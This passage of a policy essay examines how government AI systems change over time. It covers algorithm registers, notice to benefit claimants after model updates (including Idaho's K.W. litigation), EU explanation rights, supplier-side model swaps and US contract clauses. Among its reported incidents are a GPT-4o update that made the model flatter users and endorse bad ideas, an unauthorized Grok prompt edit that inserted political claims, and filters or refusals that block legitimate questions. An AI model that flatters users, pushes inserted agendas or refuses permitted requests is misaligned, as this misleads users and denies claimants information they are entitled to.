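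Enforcement is weak almost everywhere. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions in which no country had comprehensive, legally enforceable disclosure standards for public-sector AI. In the United States, where agencies are legally required to keep inventories, the Government Accountability Office reviewed 20 inventories in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

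### Repairs, and what they would have caught

Das and colleagues recommend that OMB give every system a persistent identifier, keep old answers visible and log changes to the questionnaire. They also want agencies to explain every move into or out of the top category, and public files to distinguish between kinds of missing answer. Lorenz's deadlines would address lateness. Given the questions about Avola, registers could also show the version number and date beside each assessment.

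| Repair | What it would have shown | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier, with links between merged or split entries | What became of the 801 unmatched US entries | Agencies may reuse a code for a different system |
| Earlier answers stay visible, with dates | That VA had once described its data and that country of origin had left the Hurricane Score's entry | Readers may not know whether the system or only the wording changed |
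| Log of changes to the questions | That OMB had dropped the question about human involvement | The information itself is still gone |
| Reason for every reclassification | Why 18 systems left the top category in silence | Agencies can paste in a standard sentence |
| Separate codes for late, withheld and no longer required | Which of VA's blanks were only late | "Late" can last for years |
| Update within weeks of a change | The Hurricane Score's retirement, before the next yearly release | Somebody has to decide which changes count |
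| Version and date beside each assessment | Whether Avola's assessments covered the version in use | The assessment may be poor |

The persistent identifier should come first because it takes almost no work to add and the other repairs are much less useful without it. The 2024 file would have needed one more column. The identifier also has to stay the same when the register itself changes, as when Amsterdam's register moved into the national one.

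Adding a box to the form would not be enough to explain reclassifications, as the Justice Department's 32 identical sentences show. Das and colleagues propose that agencies name the responsible office, describe the evidence, and say whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed. The last question is the most valuable. If officials had to answer it for every significant edit, and not only for a new category, readers of the Hurricane Score's entry would know whether country of origin had been removed from the model or only from the description.

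With more frequent updates, agencies with hundreds of systems could spend much of their time confirming that nothing had changed, and officials who receive a reminder every four months may start confirming entries without checking them. The fictional city could avoid most of this work by keeping its register entry short and linking it to the change log. The entry for BEN-014 would describe what the system does and list the current version and its start date. When staff logged version 6, the software could update the version and date automatically and prompt an official to check whether the description was still true.

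None of these repairs would expose a change that an agency keeps out of its records. Even if ICE had had a register entry for its detention tool in 2017, with every possible recommendation listed and every old version available, the entry could still have listed "release" for a year after the tool stopped recommending it. Someone with access to the system would have had to compare it with the entry to find the error.

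## Telling the people whose cases are affected

People who lose money or care after a system changes are unlikely to look up the change in a register. They usually learn about it, if at all, from a letter about their own case. Most laws entitle them to an explanation of the decision, but few require the agency to mention that the system has changed.

### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution bars governments from taking a person's property without due process, meaning a fair procedure, and government benefits can count as property. In the Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York residents had lost welfare payments, or were about to, without a hearing. The Court held that before ending payments, the state must give each person timely notice detailing its reasons and a chance to answer them in person. It reasoned that someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to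 live on while contesting the decision.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court let officials stop disability payments without a prior hearing. Under that decision, when deciding which safeguards are required, judges weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. A recent change to a model arguably raises the risk of a mistake, because staff know least about a version's errors when it is new.

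The US Supreme Court asked for much less when Congress changed a rule for everyone. Congress had reduced the share of earnings that officials ignored when calculating food stamps from 20 to 18 percent, and Massachusetts told more than 16,000 recipients by form letter that their benefits would fall or stop, without saying which. In *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), the majority accepted this, holding that the legislative process had provided all the process that was due. Justice Brennan, dissenting, objected that the letters contained nothing about any recipient's own case, such as the old and new amounts. Connecticut's guidance lists similar mass changes to food benefits among the situations that require no notice.

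In *Atkins*, the government's lawyer told the US Supreme Court that officials had made no new finding about anyone, only "a new computation using data that was already in the file." An agency that retrains a model could make the same argument, but Congress had voted publicly on the new percentage in *Atkins*, and nobody votes on a model's weights. Recipients could also calculate the effect of the new percentage themselves. For a household earning $500 a month, the amount of earnings ignored fell from $100 to $90. A claimant who has never seen a model's weights can't calculate the effect of retraining it.

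### How Idaho cut disability budgets

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for home care for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. K.W., for whom the leading case is named, was 30 and had severe epilepsy and an assessed functional age of 15 months, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*. Doctors had determined that K.W. needed care around the clock.

Every year an assessor interviews each participant and enters the answers into a budget tool. The tool is a statistical model that starts from a fixed sum, called the constant, and adds or subtracts money for each answer. For one participant in 2011, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for age and added $8,881.87 for living situation, then made other adjustments.

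In July 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare lowered the constant from $54,965.65, changed the weights and dropped some variables, including whether a person needed help with mobility, according to the federal appeals ruling in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (9th Cir. 2015). The department said it wanted to capture people's living situations. A lower constant need not mean a lower budget if other items add more, but many budgets fell that autumn, some by as much as 42 percent according to the complaint.

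The department sent each person a letter with a new total and said it came from the needs inventory and a review of the case file. The letters gave no reason for the cut, so a person whose condition had stayed the same could not tell that the formula had changed. The Associated Press (2016) reported that officials later offered to share the budget information with 12 residents if they promised to keep it secret. The residents refused and went ahead with a lawsuit.

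Federal judge B. Lynn Winmill temporarily restored the plaintiffs' budgets in February 2012 and extended the protection to everyone in the program in 2014. The department argued on appeal that a lower budget took nothing away, because it applied only to the coming year and people could appeal it. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the budget effectively capped the services a person could receive. It added that people need to know the reasons for a cut to prepare for the appeal hearing the department cited.

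Judge Winmill rejected three versions of the notice. On the third, an assessor could tick boxes to say that the participant's answers had changed, that the assessor had "observed or verified" this, or that there was some other reason. Winmill objected that an assessor could rely on someone else's comments and tick "verified" without explaining anything. The department gave six examples of other reasons, such as new documents or a move to a different type of support. None of them was a change to the tool, although such a change had started the dispute. The model wording in *Memorandum Decision and Order* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) is better because it requires an explanation whenever a cut comes from anything besides the person's assessment scores.

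*K.W.* therefore covers the change as well as the decision, at least when the change is why someone's benefits fell. Winmill also went beyond the notices and found that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process by itself. The department had started with 3,512 records and could use only 733 to build it. One of the faulty records gave a participant a budget of $24 million. (Winmill put the unused share at 66 percent, but this appears to leave out 1,300 records that the department discarded at the start. With them, it is 79 percent.)

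The department had never checked how many people the tool left with too little money, though its own staff estimated 10 to 15 percent. It had once let employees reconsider the tool's figures, and they raised 62 percent of the budgets they reviewed. People with strong cases were probably more likely to ask for a review, so 62 percent is not an error rate for the whole program. The department abolished the reviews, even though such frequent increases were a reason to keep them.

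In a settlement approved in January 2017, the department agreed to replace the tool and to let participants and the public inspect and copy the state's past, present and future budget models. Until it replaces the tool, each participant keeps the highest budget they have had since July 1, 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, a plain-language page for participants. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* estimates that the earlier court order restored about $30 million of assistance a year.

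The department then chose a replacement assessment whose publisher would not let participants see the user's manual. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), magistrate judge Candy Dale refused to let the department withhold the manual from participants appealing a cut, because without it the assessment "remains a black box for participants." The publisher stopped working with Idaho. In March 2025 Winmill held the department in contempt for missing its deadline, and by January 2026 it was back at "square one," according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The ruling on the manual was right, but participants would have lost much less time if someone had asked the publisher about disclosure before choosing the assessment.

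### European rights to an explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

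Giving people a complex formula isn't enough. One acceptable approach is to tell them how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" matter after an update, because an agency can't properly answer a question about a March decision by describing the version it installed in April. But the suggested comparison changes the person's data but keeps the system the same. A claimant could learn that the city would have paid at once if they had not moved house, without learning that it would have done so despite the move under the version used a month earlier.

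Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person who is seriously affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk AI system can ask the organization that used it for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if a human makes the final decision. The explanation doesn't have to compare the system with an earlier version. It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet, because the Act already applies in general but its main rules for high-risk systems do not.

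French law generally requires an agency that bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm to say so in the decision. If the person asks, the agency must explain how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where they came from, and which parameters and weights it applied to that person's situation. An agency that makes a decision entirely by algorithm and omits the required statement risks having the decision annulled. When the weights change, the law doesn't require agencies to volunteer the old ones, but someone who asked both before and after the change could compare the answers.

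| Law | Does the person have to ask? | Does it cover the change? |
|---|---|---|
| US due process after *K.W.* | No | Yes, if it caused the cut |
| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Yes, for this explanation | Only by identifying the logic actually used |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Not expressly |
| French administrative law | Only for the details | Not expressly |

### A letter that mentions the change

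After lowering its cut-off, the fictional city could write like this to someone whose claim now goes to review:

> We have not paid your October 6 claim yet because a computer system selected it for a caseworker to check. This does not mean you did anything wrong. On September 1 we changed the system from version 3 to version 4, which selects more claims. We used version 4 for yours. Under version 3, we would have paid you without a check. The main reasons for the selection were your new address and a rent figure that differs from your landlord's. If either is wrong, please tell us by October 20. If you need the money urgently, you can call us and a caseworker can release it today. You can appeal by November 6, and the advice center will help you free of charge. You can also complain about this change to the system. You can ask us for the data we used and the results from both versions.

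The letter separates an appeal about facts from a complaint about the rule, because a claimant could prove every fact correct and still lose under a bad rule. In Idaho, hearing officers could send a case back but could not change a budget themselves. Between 10 and 15 percent of participants appealed, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014), but challenging the formula required a class action.

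The comparison is easy here because only the cut-off changed. It is harder when a person's circumstances and the system change in the same year. If an Idaho participant's budget fell from $40,000 to $30,000, the department could separate the causes by running the old tool on the new answers:

| Tool | Answers | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Last year's | $40,000 |
| Old | This year's | $38,000 |
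| New | This year's | $30,000 |

The new answers account for $2,000 of the cut and the new tool for $8,000. A doctor's letter might win back the $2,000, but the participant would have to challenge the tool to recover the rest. (Running the new tool on last year's answers could give a different split, so an agency should use the same order for everyone.)

To make this comparison, the agency has to keep a working copy of the old version, including its cut-offs and the code that prepares the data. It also needs the person's data as they stood on the day of the decision. If staff later overwrite an address with a corrected one, they may be unable to reproduce the result. Keeping personal data creates a privacy risk, so the agency should restrict access to the data and delete them once the period for challenges and corrections has passed.

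Sometimes the comparison is impossible. The city's version 5 needed weekly earnings, which the tax office stopped supplying when version 6 began. The letter should explain this and give the test results for similar claimants. In Idaho, the old and new tools relied on different interviews. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the federal Medicaid agency told the state to run them side by side for a time, but the department postponed the new tool because it thought two assessments would burden participants. Judge Winmill saw merit in that concern but faulted the department for deciding alone. The department could have compared the tools on a smaller group of volunteers, though the other participants would then have received only an estimate.

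### Australia's missing override

If the old system included a person's judgment, stored software cannot reproduce the old result. In Australia, assessors interview older people who want government-funded care at home and enter the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels. HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reported that a May 2025 guide let assessors accept or adjust the result. When the Support at Home program began on November 1, 2025, they could no longer adjust it.

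The main claim holds up, with two qualifications. Liao, writing for the Aged Care Guide, reports that the department removed the override before the tool went live, so assessors seem to have lost a promised power rather than one they were using in the new program. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* says that assessors can still override the classification in a few predefined circumstances.

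Officials told a Senate inquiry that they made the decision before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That budget came out in May 2024. If both accounts are right, the guide offered assessors an override a year after the government had decided to remove it.

The department did tell HelloCare that the tool is a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not artificial intelligence. Applicants can therefore look up the kind of rules that Idaho's participants had to sue to see. But people had asked for the technical specifications, apparently without success. HelloCare (2026) reported that the government removed the override without public consultation or an announcement. This is a critic's account, but the inquiry and the outdated guide make it credible.

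Aged Care Minister Sam Rae told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input; it relies on assessors documenting their advice", as quoted in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). His statement is true of the inputs but doesn't address what happens when an assessor thinks the result is wrong. An escalation route was added later, though Liao notes that it falls short of a full override. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has been investigating complaints about the tool.

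Arkansas limited overrides for the sake of consistency, which is a fair reason, but an applicant should at least be told when the assessor disagreed with the result. The department could let assessors record the level they would have chosen, and could print it in the letter beside the tool's. This would give applicants evidence for an appeal and show the department where the tool's results most often differ from the assessors' judgment.

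### Whether people will read the letters

Officials can fairly object that people already receive more government letters than they read. In Idaho, Penny Klossner, who helped participants arrange their services, testified that most of her clients could not read the budget notice. A program manager said, in effect, that the department expected guardians and support teams to help. But almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the department paid no one specifically to work on appeals. Judge Winmill ordered the department to plan for a competent helper to commit to each case before it confirmed a cut. The department now pays trained helpers, who can use a detailed explanation even if the participant can't.

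Telling affected people about a change need not require many more letters. When the city moved from version 5 to version 6, only 1,200 of the 100,000 claims in its test were newly flagged. Those claimants would get a letter about the review anyway, so the city would only have to add a few sentences about the change. The other 98,800 claimants would need no individual notice, and anyone interested could read the change log.

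### Reopening past decisions

When an agency corrects a fault, it also has to decide what to do about the people the fault has already harmed. The order in *K.W.* restored budgets from then on but did not compensate people for care they had already lost. The Ninth Circuit explained that federal courts generally cannot make a state pay for past losses if the state invokes its constitutional immunity, but a state can still choose to pay. Under the rules in force at the time of *Goldberg*, welfare recipients who won a hearing received everything officials had wrongly withheld.

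An agency doesn't need to reopen old cases every time it changes a policy. If the city raises its cut-off again next year because reviews cost too much, its earlier flags will still have been correct under the old rule. A coding error is different because the resulting decisions were wrong when staff made them. If PATTERN's scoring errors delayed a federal prisoner's release, correcting only future scores would not remedy that delay.

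Agencies should look for these cases themselves. If they wait for appeals, they will mostly help people who have the time and support to complain. If the city has stored the inputs, it could run the corrected version on every case the fault might have affected and contact the people whose results changed. Caseworkers would have to check the serious or uncertain cases, which could delay new claims, so the city might start with people who are still losing money or care. It should be slower to recover money from people who gained from its mistake, since they may have spent it in good faith.

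Even a short delay can cause harm that needs repair. In the city's test, version 6 wrongly flagged 440 people with irregular pay whom version 5 would not have flagged. By the time the city fixes such a fault, most of those affected will have their money, but some may have paid late fees on their rent. The city could refund those fees and mark the flags as mistakes, so that nobody later trains a model to treat them as signs of a suspicious claim. It should also call the people who dropped their claims when it asked for payslips, because they may still be entitled to the money and have no decision to appeal.

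## Changes made by suppliers

A city cannot tell claimants about a change to its benefits system unless it knows about the change. When a supplier runs the software, the system can change without any official deciding to change it. The city may find out from a caseworker who is confused by the system's behavior, or it may never find out.

### New behavior under an old name

Suppose the fictional city buys its benefits chatbot from a local software firm. The firm writes the system prompt and sends each claimant's question to a language model, which may be run by its developer or by a hosting company such as Amazon. Up to three companies can therefore change what a claimant reads, and the city has a contract only with the software firm.

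The developer can put a new model behind an existing name. Many developers offer an alias, a general name that leads to whichever version they currently recommend. The Chinese company DeepSeek has kept the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, but Abraham and Bucknall found ten releases behind that name over nineteen months in the company's release notes. If the software firm uses such an alias, the chatbot gets each new model as soon as the developer switches, without any change to the firm's code.

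Suppliers also edit safety filters, which are separate programs that block certain questions or answers. A filter meant to stop people from getting help buying drugs might block a claimant's question about whether a drug conviction affects housing benefit. Other software routes each message to one of several models, and a supplier can save money by sending more messages to a smaller model. A host can store a model's weights less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run but can alter its answers.

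Two agencies that both report using the same model may be running different systems. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's hosting service by default applies a content filter that OpenAI's own service does not. Of the seven hosts they studied, only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it stores each model's weights.

The city can detect some changes without the supplier's help. Suppose the chatbot advises people to apply in 90 percent of its answers to 200 test questions. The supplier then sends 30 percent of messages to a smaller model that gives this advice only 60 percent of the time. The overall rate falls to 81 percent (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60). If staff ask each question 20 times, about 3,240 of the 4,000 answers will advise applying, down from 3,600, and chance alone would seldom move the total by more than 40. But staff can't determine from the test whether the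 supplier rerouted messages, edited a filter or replaced the model, so they need the supplier's records to write a proper change log entry.

### What suppliers publish

Suppliers publish little about changes to models already in use. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary access to each company's API, the interface through which other software uses a model. One researcher did the scoring and the other checked the evidence. They also scored seven hosts on four questions, and six of them got three points.

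The developers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37, which Abraham and Bucknall convert to 44.4 percent. Cohere and AI21 could earn only 35 points each because they have no comparable chatbot, so the developers as a group earned 45 percent of the points available to them. OpenAI earned the most points, with 23 out of 37. Cohere earned a slightly higher percentage, with 22 out of 35, and Meta came last with 8 points.

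Eight of the nine developers keep a public changelog, but most of these cover launches and prices. Fewer than half of the developers document behavior changes to existing models. Abraham and Bucknall give the number as both "four of nine" and 3/9 in the same sentence, and their tables don't show which is correct. Only two developers point out changes that affect safety.

None of the nine suppliers lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main." Customers can request a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07," but the report doesn't identify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic comes closest because it names the exact version it tested, but customers still can't check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name are the ones it tested.

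Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so a customer who recorded the code during a test can later confirm that the deployment is identical. A company that keeps its model secret would find this harder, but it could at least let an auditor check the same way.

The scorecard measures only what the public can see, so a low score doesn't prove that a company hides changes from its customers. A large agency, for example, may receive private notices. But six of the nine developers have terms that could discourage customers from checking for changes themselves. Cohere expressly prohibits using its service for benchmarking (standardized testing). The other five restrict using their services to develop competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could extend to benchmarking. A city testing its own chatbot isn't building a competitor,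 so I worry mainly about wording like Cohere's.

### Two changes explained afterwards

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The model began flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas, and OpenAI started to reverse the update three days later. On May 2, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

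OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little information. Its later account gave the dates, the cause, the tests and the failure to act on a warning, which is most of what a good change log entry needs. OpenAI suggested that several changes that each looked beneficial alone might have caused the problem in combination. An agency that assesses every change separately could miss such combined effects.

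The update went to ChatGPT, so software that requested an older dated version of GPT-4o would have kept its previous behavior. Requesting a dated version would not have helped with xAI's failure the following month, because the model stayed the same. Early on May 14, somebody edited the system prompt of Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

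The next day xAI said that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the edit was unauthorized and had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person responsible. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts online, stop employees from editing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts gives outsiders a dated record of authorized edits but doesn't let them confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

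Users noticed both problems quickly because the chatbots were popular and the answers were strange. A city chatbot that wrongly discouraged a few hundred claimants a year from applying would probably not get the same attention.

### Terms worth having in the contract

An agency can get more information through its contract than a supplier offers the public. The most basic protection is a pinned version, which is a named snapshot of a model that the supplier does not alter. It lets the agency decide when to switch versions, at least for a while. Five of the nine developers in the scorecard document such a version.

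Suppliers eventually retire pinned versions. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Retirement dates for the same model can also differ between companies. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed a date in September. An agency therefore needs advance notice from whichever company runs its model, and enough time to test the replacement on its own cases before the old version is retired. It also needs access to the supplier's change records, because a supplier can introduce a new filter or system prompt without changing the pinned model.

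The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), governs how US agencies buy language models. It does not require pinned versions, advance notice or a test before a version change. In a footnote, Vought, the office's director, only suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features or components.

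The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for federal agencies, went further in a contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. Before replacing a model, a contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to the old and new versions at the same time. The overlap must last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, Zava reports. The agency can also run automated tests on the system as its users receive it. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so a ban on benchmarking in those terms should not prevent these tests.

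According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must also report material changes that increase bias, weaken safety limits or make answers less accurate or useful. They have seven days from when they identify the change, so a contractor that does little testing may never have anything to report. The duty also covers only changes for the worse. A stricter filter that blocked questions about drug convictions would strengthen the safety limits, so to show that the duty applied, the agency would have to argue that the filter had made the chatbot less useful.

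An earlier draft, which GSA proposed in June 2026, would have covered that filter more easily if the edit was planned and material. It would have required contractors to give 30 days' written notice before any planned material change affecting services, including a new or materially changed model. Each notice would have described the change, its drawbacks, how the contractor had evaluated it and how to reverse it, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Neither Will nor Zava mentions this general duty when describing the final clause.

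Contractors often depend on another company's model. If that company decides to retire it, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. This is fair to a small software firm that doesn't control the date, but it can leave the agency with less than the 30 days it might expect. Zava advises buyers to ask for the original notice alongside the contractor's migration plan.

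When a system takes several steps to produce an answer, the contractor must summarize them, including which model handled the request and which sources it retrieved. This applies only if the system performs and records those functions. Staff investigating a sudden change in a chatbot's advice could use the summary to find out whether the supplier had rerouted their questions. The clause covers language models but not statistical models that score benefit claims. It includes language models in office software, which often has no separate entry in the US inventory.

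The EU's model clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, are voluntary templates that a public body can attach to its own contract, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version requires suppliers to provide technical documentation and update it after a "substantial modification", a high threshold that a small filter edit might not meet. It also has terms on audits and on information for the buyer's algorithm register.

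| Contract term | M-26-04 | GSA's 2026 clause | EU model clauses, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Not required | Only indirectly, through access to the old model during the overlap | Not a standard term |
| Advance notice | Not required | Mainly through the overlap; third-party retirements passed on within five business days | No standard period for replacing a model |
| Test before switching | Not required | Reasonable efforts to allow 30 or 15 days | No standard trial period |
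| Change records | Agencies should consider updated disclosures | Reports of harmful changes; routing records where they exist | Updated documentation after a substantial modification |

Suppliers have good reasons to resist some of these terms. They may need to change a filter within hours when people find a way around it, and running old models for a few customers ties up expensive computers. A contract can address both problems by accepting same-day notice for urgent security changes and setting an end date for each pinned version. Bargaining power is a bigger problem, because a large developer may negotiate with GSA but offer a city only its standard terms. Cities would do better to buy jointly or choose a software firm that already has these rights.

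An agency may be unable to tell the public what it knows about a supplier's change. GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documentation unless a specific legal requirement applied. The city could avoid this problem by requiring every supplier notice to include a short statement for publication. The statement would give the old and new versions, the date, the component and the expected effect on users, while the technical evidence stayed confidential. Staff could copy the statement into the change log and add their own test results.

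### When the government directs the supplier

Governments sometimes ask suppliers to change how their models behave. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," that set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful, prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favor "ideological dogmas."

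M-26-04 turned these principles into purchasing rules. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way to report answers that violate the principles, and a summary of the model, system or data. They may also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, bias test results, and any controls a reseller has added. Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

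All this information goes to the agency. The memo does not require the agency to publish it or to tell users when it changes. If a supplier edits a federal chatbot's prompt and a claimant then gets a different answer, the claimant would not learn of the edit through these rules, although an official might have the old and new prompts on file.

There is a reasonable case for the policy. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that Vought presented it as "increasing trust" in AI. People of every political view pay for government chatbots and have to rely on them, and a buyer is entitled to specify what it wants. Few people would object to a model that admits when the evidence is uncertain. Asking for prompts and bias tests can also expose a political slant that a supplier would otherwise not disclose. The order permits developers to encode partisan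 judgments if these are "readily accessible to the end user," which gives developers some reason to be open about them.

Critics doubt that the rules will work as intended. Hickok (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that existing contracts receive weak scrutiny. Agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable," though they should do so before extending a contract. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised major concerns about GSA's June draft, including its version of the principles.

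Deciding what counts as neutral is harder. GSA's March draft gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma, which is itself a political judgment. The government could also test models against benchmarks it had no duty to disclose. Secrecy makes it harder for suppliers to tune a model to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the test is fair. A fair compromise would be to publish the topics and scoring rules but keep the individual questions private.

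GSA's final clause dropped most of this language. Contractors must now use reasonable efforts to make their models accurate and objective, Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’*. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice, Will reports.

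These powers can lead a supplier to change a deployed system without a formal order. Suppose a federal employee reports that a chatbot's answer about racial disparities in a benefits program is biased. Under M-26-04, agencies need a process for such reports, and their contracts should let them terminate the agreement if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. The supplier might respond by instructing the chatbot to avoid the subject. The new answers might be better or worse, but the only record of why they changed could be an exchange of emails.

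GSA's March draft would have gone further by requiring contractors, when asked, to implement later Office of Management and Budget directives on AI "to the maximum extent possible." A new directive could have changed the answers of systems already in use. The draft also barred models from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies, though it did not require retraining. An agency could have good reasons for either demand, such as stopping a chatbot from refusing legitimate questions about drug treatment, but the public would need to know that the government had made the demand.

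M-26-04 lets agencies ask vendors about modifications made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. It contains no duty to tell the public about modifications made at the US government's own request. An agency could fill this gap by recording in its change log each request that leads to a behavioral change, along with the instruction it gave and its legal authority for giving it.

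## Reporting failures that follow a change

An agency usually writes a change log entry before it knows how the change will turn out. If the new version then harms people or malfunctions, the agency also needs an incident report that explains what went wrong, why, whom it affected and what the agency has done for them. Most changes cause no incident, and one incident can come from several changes, so neither document can replace the other.

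Suppose version 7 of the fictional city's benefits model goes into use on June 2 with new code for adding up monthly earnings. People paid every four weeks have two paydays in some months, and the code wrongly counts the second payment as undeclared income. A caseworker notices on June 20, and version 8 replaces version 7 early on June 24. The change log shows that version 7 handled only the claims from those 22 days, about 6,000 of the year's 100,000. Staff rerun those claims through version 8 and find 150 people whom version 7 wrongly flagged. Without the logged dates, they would have to search the whole year's claims or wait for complaints.

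The log can also mislead people who haven't seen the incident report. The entry for version 7 contains test results from before launch, so someone reading it in August would think the new code had worked. The city should link the entry to the report and leave the original results in place.

### The EU's serious-incident duty

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the country where the incident occurred. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes one of these harms:

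| Harm | Deadline after the provider or user learns of the incident |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread across several countries |

These are outer limits, and the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

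An agency that uses a supplier's system must immediately report a serious incident to the supplier, and then to the authority. An agency that built the system itself will usually be the provider and have to report its own failure. The draft guidance on Article 73 is meant to help both groups, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

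The European Commission published its draft guidance on serious AI incidents, with a reporting template, in September 2025, when it still expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The EU has since postponed the main high-risk rules, so the duty probably does not bind anyone yet.

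DLA Piper (2025) reports that the draft is partly meant to clarify the definition of a serious incident, which industry had widely criticized as vague. For a benefits office, the main difficulty is the list of harms. A model that flags people because of their ethnicity would fit the last row of the table. The city's payday error delayed 150 payments, but it probably fits no row unless the delay made someone seriously ill or the error broke a specific EU rule. A public body could therefore wrongly hold back many people's money without having to report it.

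Another weakness of the deadlines is that they start only when the provider or user learns of the incident. An agency that tests its system every week will find more incidents to report than one that never checks. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after launch, but the deadlines alone give them no reason to do it well.

After reporting, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the cause. A public body that needs to repair the system quickly can still comply by notifying the authority the same day and keeping a working copy of the faulty version. The authority has seven days after being notified to take appropriate measures. It also notifies the Commission and, for breaches of fundamental rights, the public bodies that protect those rights.

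The public may never see these incident reports. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) includes transparency among the purposes of the reporting duty, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the reports or send them to the people harmed. A claimant might learn of an incident only if the authority chose to announce it.

### Duties elsewhere, and the OECD's common form

No general rule in the United States, the UK or Canada requires an agency to publish a report when its own AI system fails. US agencies must tell Congress about major security incidents, but that doesn't cover a wrong score caused by a coding error. M-25-21 also requires them to monitor high-impact AI for adverse effects, but they don't have to publish the results. Under the new federal contract clause, suppliers report harmful changes only to the agency.

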